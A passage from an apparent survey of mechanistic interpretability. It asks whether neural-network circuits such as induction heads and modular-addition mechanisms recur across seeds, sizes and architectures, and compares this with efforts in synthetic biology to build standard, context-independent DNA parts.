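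*On the geometry and topology of representations* provides the most direct evidence. If a network adds angles in its attention layer, the inputs to the next layer's neurons should lie on a circle. In both a clock network and a pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues, the points filled a disc, as expected for a pizza. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in each. The paper also reports which pair of inputs activated each neuron most in 703 newly trained networks of each architecture. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the supposed clock and pizza architectures were only 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 from a network that receives the two numbers side by side.

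This evidence is enough to reject the original description of the clock networks, because it contradicts a specific prediction in one of the networks that inspired the description. It does not show that clocks and pizzas are identical. The same paper found a large difference between the two architectures on the first of Zhong and colleagues' measurements and a smaller one on distance irrelevance, though neither measurement always distinguished them. A few neurons in the networks with learned attention also contain a component that depends directly on the sum of the inputs, as the clock account predicts. The best interpretation is that both architectures produce the same kind of circuit, which learned attention changes to varying degrees. Someone who wants to know which sums are hardest for a network would still need to measure where it falls in that range.

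The debate also concerns only some of the networks that learn the task. In the original experiments, 34% of one-layer transformers had encodings that passed a strict test for being circular, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for future study, and the theorem behind the later reanalysis may not apply to them because it assumes neurons of the wave form.

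### A seed that used another layer

Like arithmetic, bracket matching is a small task with more than one solution. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets. After "([{}", for instance, the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because "[" is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. In most of their networks, the second layer's head puts about 98% or more of its attention on this open bracket. In four networks trained on harder versions of the task, blocking that connection lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on average, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

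One additional seed reached comparable accuracy on widely separated pairs with a specialized head in the first layer instead. Sharma and colleagues call this a qualitatively different circuit but do not analyse it. The head probably does not perform the same lookup one layer earlier, because a first-layer head has access only to the tokens and their positions, not to information gathered by earlier heads.

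Four networks trained from different seeds to match a verb to its subject showed a milder difference. Blocking the second layer's connection from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of them. The fourth also sent some of the information through the first layer, so its accuracy collapsed only when the connections in both layers were blocked. Someone who had studied only the first three would have wrongly expected blocking the second layer to be enough in the fourth.

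### A catalogue of families

These results make a catalogue of fixed parts look unrealistic, at least for networks like these. A user could not learn from it whether a particular network trained to add modulo 113 has a circuit for frequency 16. A catalogue of circuit families is more plausible. Its entry for modular addition would give the general form of the neurons and the scoring formula, and leave the frequencies blank.

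Such an entry would be like a box of unlabelled resistors. Ohm's law holds for all of them, but an engineer has to measure each one before using it. For an addition network, the measurement is a Fourier transform, a standard calculation that finds how strongly each frequency is present in the weights. Once the engineer fills in the frequencies, the formula predicts which wrong answers will score highest. In networks of the pizza type, it also predicts which pairs of inputs will give the narrowest margins between the correct answer and the next best.

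Someone who knows the family can make some predictions about a new network before measuring anything. If the network has a learned encoding, it will probably use only a handful of frequencies, with most first-layer neurons each specializing in one. If it composes shuffles of five cards, it will probably use the sign and standard representations, and probably not the six-dimensional one. But knowing the family is not enough to predict the exact number of circuits or the order in which they form, and in the bracket task even the layer was uncertain.

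The user also needs to check that the new network belongs to the family. The proofs by Wu and colleagues are a good template for this check because they fail when the explanation does not fit. They failed for about half of the networks, even though all of them had the same architecture and had learned the same task.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Stander and colleagues could compare every neuron with all 156 subgroups of the five-card shuffles because mathematicians had already listed them. Nobody has a list of the ways to refuse a harmful request or recognize irony, so researchers could not tell whether they had found all the circuits for such a task or only the most common ones. Small networks also perform only one task, whereas a circuit in a language model shares neurons and attention heads with thousands of others. Chughtai and colleagues did not test larger models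 on practical tasks, and Sharma and colleagues note that finding a single matching token may favour unusually simple circuits.

Scale could also make networks more alike. Some of the simplest addition networks learn every frequency, and a large model might likewise have room for every circuit in a family. Two such models would then contain the same circuits but might rely on them to different degrees.

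## Which language-model circuits recur across seeds, sizes and architectures

A circuit that continues repeated text has turned up in transformers of many sizes, provided they have more than one layer. Its main part is the induction head. One might have expected circuits to differ more across language models than across small networks, because language models learn thousands of tasks at once.

### Induction heads

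Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next word. If each word is one token, the circuit works in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token into the token after it. The residual stream at "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "cat". The best match is the key at "sat", because of the record from step 1.
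3. The induction head copies the value at "sat", which makes the model more likely to output "sat" next.

The two heads must be in different layers because the record has to exist before the induction head can match against it. This fits the original finding by Elhage and colleagues that two-layer attention-only transformers had the circuit but one-layer ones did not. The three steps don't depend on the particular words, so the circuit also works on sequences that never occurred in training.

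Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized phrases are no help. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to output that token. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, during a short period visible as a bump in the training curve.

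The definition covers only what a head does. Olsson and colleagues could trace the two-head mechanism in small models, but they considered the same analysis of weights much more complicated in large ones. This evidence therefore shows that the behaviour recurs in large models, and it is reasonable to infer that the same mechanism produces it.

### How much in-context learning they explain

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the model's prediction error at the 500th token of a passage with its error at the 50th. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. The ability appeared in the same short period of training as the heads. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the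 improvement shifted to match. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads explain the majority of in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

Other researchers study in-context learning through few-shot tasks, in which a prompt gives several examples and the model must complete another. After "cat, cats; dog, dogs; tree", for instance, the answer is "trees". Literal copying cannot produce this answer because "trees" does not appear in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads can also match patterns more loosely, but other heads could also be responsible. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the heads in GPT-J, an open language model, that matter most on few-shot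 tasks such as forming plurals and naming capitals. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the earlier examples, much as induction heads would, but several did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

Some attention heads help build a function vector, a set of activations that represents the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares these heads with induction heads in models including Pythia and GPT-2, and treats the two as distinct but correlated mechanisms.

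Part of the dispute arises because "in-context learning" can mean either learning a task from examples or predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. A head that matters for forming plurals might contribute little to the average improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens, so both sides could be right about what they measured. The presence of induction heads is much better established than how much they contribute to in-context learning. Someone who finds them in a new model can expect it to continue repeated strings, but cannot tell from this how well it will learn a new task from examples.

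### Other seeds and other sizes

The induction circuit also recurs across seeds, at least in small models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. In the main seed, two first-layer heads attend to the previous token and two second-layer heads perform induction. The researchers measured how small changes to each head's weights affect different kinds of token, then made maps that place tokens with similar patterns close together. The maps for three more seeds had a very similar overall structure and developed in a very similar way, although some details differed.

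Trott's experiment on previous-token heads covers more models. Trott took the nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and scored every head at 16 points in training. The score for head $h$ is the average share of attention that each token gives to the one before it,

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

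Each model's highest score began to rise sharply around step 1,000. In larger models it began rising slightly earlier, climbed faster and reached a higher peak. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because 12 of the 16 checkpoints fall at or before step 1,000, when the scores are mostly still low. Any two curves that are flat until about then and high afterwards will correlate strongly, even if they differ in detail. The experiment does show that heads with this attention pattern appear within the same fairly narrow window of training in every seed. Their layer varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

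Most attention heads have no such simple description. To measure whether heads in general recur, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 versions of a GPT-style transformer, most of them from 50 different seeds each. They compared each head with the heads in the same layer of a model trained from another seed, and found the one with the most similar attention patterns on a set of prompts. A perfect match scores 1. In a model with eight layers, the average score was about 1 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Across the versions with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was usually near the middle, and the drop in stability was larger in deeper models.

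The first token of any prompt can attend only to itself, so all heads have the same attention pattern there, which raises the score substantially in short prompts. This may be one reason stability fell sharply as prompts became longer. A score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that 70% of what a head does recurs. The comparison is better for identifying which layers vary more than for measuring how much they have in common.

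Bali and colleagues also found that the heads became more alike across seeds when they trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, instead of the older Adam. The increase in similarity was clear in deeper models and in all models without neurons, and the models predicted text about equally well with either method. Switching to AdamW is perhaps the closest thing in this literature to tightening a manufacturing tolerance. A developer who wanted successive models to have similar parts could choose training methods partly for that purpose.

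They conclude that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it, which would help explain why models with different heads behave alike. But they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, and equal scores on the two measures don't indicate equal stability.

Larger circuits can persist even when their parts change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. According to Trott, the circuits developed on fairly similar schedules at every size. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, summarize the study's main result by saying that the same kind of algorithm recurs while the components that carry it out vary. A list of a circuit's heads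 at one checkpoint could therefore be out of date by the next, even if the description of the algorithm is still correct.

### Induction without attention heads

Mamba is a good test of how far induction depends on the transformer, because it has no attention heads that could form the circuit. It is a state-space model, which carries forward a fixed-size summary, called the state, and updates it at every token. Each layer also has a short convolution that mixes a token's activations with those of the three tokens before it.

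Wang and colleagues, who matched features between Pythia and Mamba, also looked for an induction circuit in the same 24-layer Mamba. They gave it texts of the form "A B ... A" and replaced the activations on one path at a time with those from a text with a different A or B. Changing the state in layer 17 reduced the score for B the most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none.

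Mamba writes the information about A and B into that state at the token after B. If the text begins "A B C", the convolution at C can use both A and B, so the pair is stored there. When A appears again, the model retrieves B from the state. A transformer records A at B itself, one token earlier than Mamba does. The researchers call Mamba's delay the "off-by-one" motif. They do not know why it forms, since Mamba could in principle store the pair without it.

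They conclude that the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm, but acknowledge that they have not measured how similar the circuits are. The claim is fair if the algorithm is "store each token with its predecessor, then look up the current token". It would be false if the algorithm also had to use two separate layers or keep a record at B.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared seven architectures on associative recall, a simplified form of the same problem. The model reads pairs of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then a query, "C", and must answer with the value paired with that key, "3". The researchers trained small models from scratch on lists of 32 pairs.

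To find where each model stored the pair, they changed the relevant key, which made the correct answer very unlikely. They then restored the original activations at a single token, between the first and second layers. If restoring the value token makes the correct answer likely again, the first layer has recorded the key there, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If only restoring the query token does so, the first layer has found the answer by itself. The table gives the probability of the correct answer in the widest version of each of the four most successful architectures. Based is a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that requires less computation, and DeltaNet, like Mamba, carries a state forward.

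| Architecture | Intact | Key changed | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 85% |

Based and the transformer use the same two-layer strategy, although Based records the previous token with a convolution instead of a previous-token head. Mamba and DeltaNet perform the whole task in one layer. Mamba and the transformer have similar accuracy, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed this difference between them.

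Arora and colleagues found the delay that Wang and colleagues had reported in Mamba's layers. In nine of the ten Mambas that learned the task to a useful degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key to the token after the value. The tenth, which had a different width and learning rate, carried the key to the value itself in the second layer.

This agreement is striking because the models had little in common besides Mamba's architecture. One was a language model with 130 million parameters, trained on a large collection of ordinary text, and the others were small models trained only to recall pairs. So a detail that doesn't carry over from transformers to Mamba might still carry over quite well from one Mamba model to another.

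The task also affects which mechanism a model learns. Mamba failed at associative recall when the researchers removed its convolution or made it too short to include the previous token. They then designed a harder task in which a key and its value can be any distance apart, so a model cannot pair them by position. Mamba learned this task even without the convolution, using a two-layer induction circuit much like a transformer's. The architecture apparently allows both solutions, and the convolution offered a shortcut.

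Two circuits for the same algorithm can also have different limits. A transformer keeps every earlier token available, but Mamba must fit all the pairs into a state of fixed size. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives how large Mamba must be for recall, and finds that both its state and its embedding (the list of numbers that encodes each token) must grow with the vocabulary. A specification for Mamba's induction circuit would therefore need a rated range that depends on these sizes, and the transformer's figures would not apply.

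### A model converted to masked diffusion

Most language models generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Because training such a model from scratch is expensive, developers sometimes convert an ordinary one by training it further. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two models of about 7 billion parameters with their converted versions: Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA.

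The researchers used four tasks. Naming the recipient in a sentence about two people and choosing a year later than a given one both depend mainly on earlier text. Combining numbers to reach a target depends on the whole answer, and filling in a missing phrase depends on the text on both sides. For each model and task, the researchers estimated how much every connection contributed to the answer and kept the top 1,000. The table shows the approximate number of shared connections, calculated from the researchers' overlap scores, and the average layer of the important components, weighted by their contribution.

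| Task | Model pair | Shared connections out of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Qwen/Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Recipient | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen/Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Reaching a target | Qwen/Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Reaching a target | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
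| Missing phrase | Qwen/Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves inherited circuits where they still suit the task and reorganizes them where they don't. The depths support this well, since the computation moved about ten layers earlier on the last two tasks and only slightly later on the recipient task. The shared connections support it less well, because in the Qwen pair the missing-phrase task kept more of them than the recipient task did.

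Some of the surviving connections clearly mattered, because removing the shared ones cut accuracy on the recipient task to 28.1%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared ones left it at 92.4%. The reorganization may also have been useful, because accuracy at reaching a target rose from 24% to 48% in the Qwen pair.

Each converted model started from the original's trained weights, so neither the starting weights nor the basic architecture can explain the differences. But the conversion changed the training objective, the data and the way the model generates text together, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes altered the circuits.

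### Differences between model families

Transformers from different developers usually differ in many ways. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how models from several families, with 1.7 billion to 9 billion parameters, compare two numbers. Qwen models of different sizes share a circuit in which a small set of attention heads writes the signal that the task needs. In the other families, the relevant information appears much earlier and is spread over many components. Someone who had studied only Qwen could have found the same circuit at several sizes and wrongly concluded that it was universal.

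Sun and Toneva also found high similarity within each family and little between them when they compared GPT-2 and Pythia on the recipient task. Besides an architecture, models in a family usually share a tokenizer and a training recipe and have similar training data, so these results do not show why their circuits are alike.

Model families may still need circuits for the same concepts. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust. For each concept, such as the "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 varied prompts that used it and recorded which neurons were active in all of them, then discarded those also active when the word "for" appeared outside a loop, for example in a comment. The share of neurons left measures how much of the circuitry is specific to the concept.

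The two models ranked the concepts similarly by this measure, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. However, for both languages, concept-specific activity peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek.

The ranking is more convincing than the location. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its output exceeded the same fixed value in both models, although one model's activations may be larger. For six Python keywords that Wilam followed layer by layer, hardly any DeepSeek neurons exceeded that value before layer 10. A peak at layers 6 to 7 may therefore be based on very few neurons. The study also compared only two models, so it can't show whether a third would agree with either.

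### Predicting one model's circuit from another's

All these comparisons begin with finding a circuit in each model. Shao and colleagues instead tried to use a circuit from a small model to predict the corresponding circuit in a larger one, which is closer to how an engineer uses a catalogue. They call the method Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment.

The method starts with a list $s_S$ of scores for how important each attention head and each block of neurons is to a task in the small model. A table of weights $W$ converts these into predicted scores for the larger model, $\hat{s}_L = s_S W$. For Llama-3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, $W$ connects 528 components in the small model to 700 in the larger one, so it has 369,600 entries.

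To learn $W$, the researchers run the larger model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one. They mix the two sets of activations, keeping more of the normal activation in components with high predicted scores. Training adjusts $W$ until the mixture gives nearly the same output as the normal prompt, and penalizes keeping too many components.

They judge a predicted circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

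$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is performance on the task, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything corrupted. If the full model scores 90, the corrupted model 10 and the circuit 50, the faithfulness is 0.5. The final score combines faithfulness over circuits of many sizes. It can exceed 1, because a circuit sometimes outperforms the full model.

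On the move from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, predicting the circuit worked better on average than searching for it directly in the larger model. Shao and colleagues learned $W$ from five tasks and predicted the circuit for a sixth. The score averaged 0.44 over the six choices of held-out task, compared with 0.38 for a standard direct search and 0.25 for a random $W$. The prediction depended on information from the small model, since shuffling that model's scores reduced performance on every task, usually to near the random level. A simple rule that matched components by relative depth scored 0.25 throughout.

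But the direct search is a weak standard here, because it scored between 0.25 and 0.28 on three of the six tasks, barely better than random. The comparison is a much harder test when the direct search works well, as this table for multiple-choice questions shows. The table shows the best result from three ways of training $W$. The last column gives the fraction of the gap between the random and direct-search scores that the predicted circuit closed.

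| Small model → larger model | Random | Predicted | Direct search | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

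Shao and colleagues report higher recovery, between 28% and 33% for Qwen, because they divide the predicted score by the direct score without subtracting the random score. By that measure, a random $W$ would recover between 22% and 25%.

Shao and colleagues suggest that larger gaps in size make prediction harder. Their table gives little support for this, since prediction was slightly worse for the smaller step to the 8-billion-parameter Llama than for the larger step. Qwen's poor results are also surprising because *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports consistent circuits for comparing numbers in that family. The two findings could both be right if the Qwen models share a circuit that this method fails to carry across. The method considers components but not the connections between them, which Shao and colleagues name as a limitation.

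More importantly, the experiment does not predict the circuits of a model nobody has examined. In the hardest setting, which the researchers call "zero-shot", only the task is new, because they had already learned $W$ by intervening in the larger model on tens of thousands of examples from other tasks. An engineer would likewise have to test each new machine extensively before the catalogue could be used for it. That could still save work if one round of testing served many later tasks, and the Llama result from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters suggests that it sometimes might.

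### Traits of the circuits that recur

Previous-token heads and induction heads are simple, they help to predict almost any kind of text, and attention is well suited to forming them. Trott argues that induction heads are good candidates for generalization because they are useful for predicting almost any text. They operate on sequences of tokens, which are what the model processes, and tracking earlier sequences is an obvious way to predict the next token.

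A task's simplicity alone does not seem to be enough for the same circuit to recur across models. Comparing two numbers is simple, yet model families do it differently. One possible reason is that nearly every document contains repeated text, while few tokens in ordinary text depend on which of two numbers is larger. Training would then strongly favor a good induction circuit but only weakly favor any particular circuit for comparison.

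Research on models' outputs fits this explanation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much predictions differ between models trained from different seeds. During training, the predictions first become more alike, then diverge, and in larger models slowly converge again. They converge faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare tokens and content words. The recall experiments show that models can make similar predictions with different circuits, but training does appear to constrain models most on what appears most often in their training data.

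Architecture mainly affects how a model carries out an algorithm. Transformers and Mamba both learn induction, but where they store the pair depends on whether they have attention heads or a short convolution. The Qwen results suggest that model family also matters, perhaps because models in the same family share data and a training recipe.

The existing evidence cannot properly separate these traits because the best-studied circuits have all of them. Researchers also tend to choose simple circuits, which are the easiest to trace, so the literature probably makes recurrence look more common than it is. A better test would compare circuits of similar complexity that models use at very different rates, across many seeds and more than one model family. If frequent use is what matters, the frequently used circuits should recur more often.

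## Whether a part behaves the same in new surroundings

A part is context-dependent when the system around it changes how it behaves. Sometimes the part stays where it is but receives inputs that nobody tested, as when Ariane 5's faster trajectory caused a numeric overflow in the guidance software. Sometimes someone moves the part to a different system, where its neighbours affect it differently. A voltage regulator's data sheet covers both cases by giving limits for the supply voltage and for the current that the rest of the circuit may draw. A rated range for a mechanism in a neural network would have to specify both the texts and the networks for which the description holds.

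Synthetic biologists have spent more than two decades on this problem. They try to make standard components from DNA that evolved in living cells, so they too start with parts that nobody designed to be interchangeable.

### A data sheet for a piece of DNA

A cell makes a protein in two stages. First, an enzyme called RNA polymerase copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), starting from a stretch of DNA called a promoter. Then ribosomes attach to the mRNA at a binding site just before the coding sequence and build the protein. Promoters and binding sites control how much protein the cell makes, so they are obvious candidates for a parts catalogue.

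Canton and colleagues proposed describing biological parts as engineers describe other devices, partly to guide the refinement of the parts and partly to support research on combining them reliably. Their example is a receiver made of five DNA parts, which detects a chemical that some bacteria use to signal to each other. Canton and Labno (2008), in *BBa_F2620*, condensed their measurements of it into a one-page data sheet. The input is the concentration $x$ of the chemical, and the output is the number of RNA polymerases per second that the device sends on to the next gene:

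$$P = 6.6 \times \frac{x^{1.6}}{K^{1.6} + x^{1.6}}, \qquad K = 1.5\ \text{nanomolar}.$$

When the signal is at 1.5 nanomolar, the output is 3.3 polymerases per second in each cell, half the maximum. If the next part needs 5 per second, a designer can calculate that the signal must be about 3 nanomolar. Measuring the output in polymerases per second also helps to define an interface, since any gene without its own promoter can take that output as its input.

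The sheet gives a response time of less than a minute and shows how strongly the device responds to seven related chemicals. The device kept working for more than 92 doublings of the bacterial culture without the signal and more than 56 with a strong signal. But these numbers come from one strain of *E. coli*, in one growth medium at 37 °C. The sheet lists other compatible strains and downstream devices but gives no measurements for them. It therefore describes the receiver's response to new inputs well but contains little information about its behaviour in new surroundings.

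### A score for context dependence

Mutalik, Guimarães and colleagues (2013), in *Quantitative estimation of activity and quality for collections of functional genetic elements*, measured the effect of surroundings directly. They built 154 combinations from 7 promoters, 11 versions of the region containing the ribosome binding site, and 2 genes, one for a green fluorescent protein and one for a red. The results could be erratic. One promoter produced about 6 times as much red fluorescence as green with one binding region, but about 37 times as much green as red with another.

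The model treats the logarithm of the output as a sum of contributions from the promoter, the binding region and the gene, plus interaction terms for particular combinations. If all the interactions were zero, one measurement of a new part in any combination would be enough to characterize it. The binding region accounted for about 46% of the variation in fluorescence and the promoter for 37%, so most of the variation was predictable from the parts separately. Most of the rest came from the junction between the binding region and the gene, whose interaction accounted for another 14%. All the other interactions together accounted for less than 4%.

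Mutalik and colleagues proposed a statistic called quality, which is high when a part's activity varies little from one context to another. A promoter that never works would have high quality, because its activity would be zero in every context. Three of the binding regions had about the same average activity but differed in quality, because the gene that followed had almost no effect on the activity of one and a larger effect on the other two.

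Testing every part in every combination would soon become too expensive. Estimates of the most context-sensitive promoter's activity from a single combination varied about eightfold, depending on the binding region used. However, two well-chosen binding regions were enough to estimate any promoter's average activity to within 15%. The researchers could identify those two only because they had already measured every combination, and they checked the shortcut on the same parts, so it might be less accurate for parts from another source.

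### How far biologists have reduced the problem

Once the team knew which junction caused the trouble, they redesigned it. The mRNA often folds back on itself where the binding region meets the gene, which can hide the binding site from ribosomes. The folding depends on the gene, so the same binding site can work well with one gene and badly with another. The redesign, described in *Precise and reliable gene expression via standard transcription and translation initiation elements* (Mutalik, Guimarães and colleagues, 2013), places a very short extra gene in front of the main one, with the main gene's binding site inside the extra gene. Ribosomes reading the extra gene pull the folds apart and expose the site.

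The researchers tested 22 binding sites with 14 genes in both the old and the new arrangement. The new arrangement cut the share of variation due to the junction from 16% to 1.5%. With one binding site, the old arrangement produced about 142 times as much of one protein as of another, while the new one reduced that ratio to 1.5. When the design was combined with standardized promoters, about 93% of genes came within a factor of two of the intended output, compared with about 47% for the best earlier design software. A factor of two is still a wide tolerance by the standards of electronics, since it would allow a 1 kΩ resistor to have any value from 500 to 2,000 ohms.

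Biologists have since made such insulation routine in *E. coli*. *The Coli Toolkit (CTK)* offers 156 parts, including 12 insulators that cut the mRNA so that it begins the same way whichever promoter comes before it. But parts can also interfere without touching each other, because they share a limited supply of ribosomes and other machinery. *Integrating Recombinase-Based Feedback and Feedforward Control for Optimal Resource Decoupling* lists several remedies, such as giving groups of genes their own supply or adding feedback that compensates for changes in demand.

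Changing the cell remains harder. In *Fine-Tuning Genetic Circuits via Host Context and RBS Modulation* (2025), Chan, Winter and colleagues built nine versions of a genetic switch and put each into three kinds of bacteria. Moving the switch to another host caused large shifts in its performance. A review of such experiments, *Broad-Host-Range Synthetic Biology* (Chan, Bjerg and Bernstein, 2025), concludes that the field is still far from a model that predicts performance across hosts. It also reports that similar physiology predicts whether two hosts will run a device the same way better than evolutionary relatedness does.

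Some properties of a part stay the same in new surroundings. Gao and Wang's *Toward predictable universal genetic circuit design* (2024) describes experiments by Qin and colleagues on gene-repressing proteins in four bacterial species. Each protein took effect at the same concentration, and with the same sharpness, in all four. The researchers could use these values to design working logic gates for a species much less familiar to engineers than *E. coli*.

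Marken, Prator and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Measurement of Synthetic Repression Curves Reveals Design Challenges*, found something similar when they moved the same gates from growing *E. coli* to starved cells that had stopped growing. The input to each gate is a repressor protein at concentration $x$, and the output is

$$y = \frac{\beta}{1 + (x/K)^n} + \alpha,$$

where $\beta$ sets the output without any repressor, $\alpha$ is the small output that remains under full repression, $K$ is the concentration at which the gate switches, and $n$ is the sharpness of the switch. In starved cells $K$ and $n$ hardly changed, but $\beta$ fell more than a hundredfold.

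That one change is enough to break a larger circuit. In a hypothetical pair of gates from the paper, the first gate's output ranges from 0.3 to about 200 and is the input to the second, which switches at 3. If $\beta$ falls a hundredfold in the first gate, its highest output is only about 2, so the second gate never switches. Someone who had measurements only from growing cells would expect the pair to work, but adding one more number to the data sheet, for starved cells, would let them predict the failure.

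Biologists have not made parts fully independent of their hosts, as Hueso-Gil, Miró-Bueno and Goñi-Moreno (2026) note in *Growth control as a central regulator for tuning the cellular context*. They have made some parts dependable in one well-studied species under laboratory conditions, mainly by redesigning or insulating the parts. Researchers who study an already trained network have to work with the parts it already has.

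### One circuit on many versions of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found with prompts from one version of a task still works on prompts from another version in the same model. They used GPT-2 small, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The four tasks were naming the recipient in a sentence about two or more people, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. They wrote 32 versions of these tasks, varying the grammar, complexity or subject matter.

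For each version of the task, they took the 5% of the model's connections that mattered most as the circuit and measured its faithfulness (a score of 1 matches the whole model). They then ran the circuit on a second version and compared its score with that of the second version's own circuit. They counted the transfer as a failure if the first circuit scored lower by more than the measurement noise. The table gives the results for 136 pairs of versions.

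| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, but 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded when each direction is counted separately. These totals depend heavily on the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. Every transfer succeeded on the repeated-sequence task, which researchers use to study induction heads.

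In one example of Rai and colleagues' box task, the prompt puts a key in one box and a rose in another, and the model must name the object in the first box. With longer lists, the researchers found a separate circuit for each position asked about. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Performance fell steadily with distance from the first position, so the circuit's specification would need to state which list positions it is rated for.

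Rai and colleagues suggest two explanations for one-way transfer. One version's mechanism might include the other's, or the two might be distinct mechanisms that partly overlap. The first explanation would help an engineer building a catalogue, who could characterize the more inclusive circuit and use it for both versions. But the engineer would have to find out which explanation is correct before doing this.

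A circuit with high faithfulness can still combine two largely separate mechanisms, each with its own limits. When the researchers mixed addition prompts with box prompts and searched for a single circuit in Llama, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Their addition-only circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and their box-only circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the box circuit and 28% with both.

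### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

The size of the parts also affects whether they behave the same in new surroundings, as Li and Subramani found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 billion to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they identified the 10% of parts that contributed most to the model's answer. They defined the task's circuit as the parts identified in at least half of the examples.

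A circuit is consistent if different examples of the task rely on the same parts. The task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of the whole components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) that an example relied on, but only 3.9% of the individual neurons.

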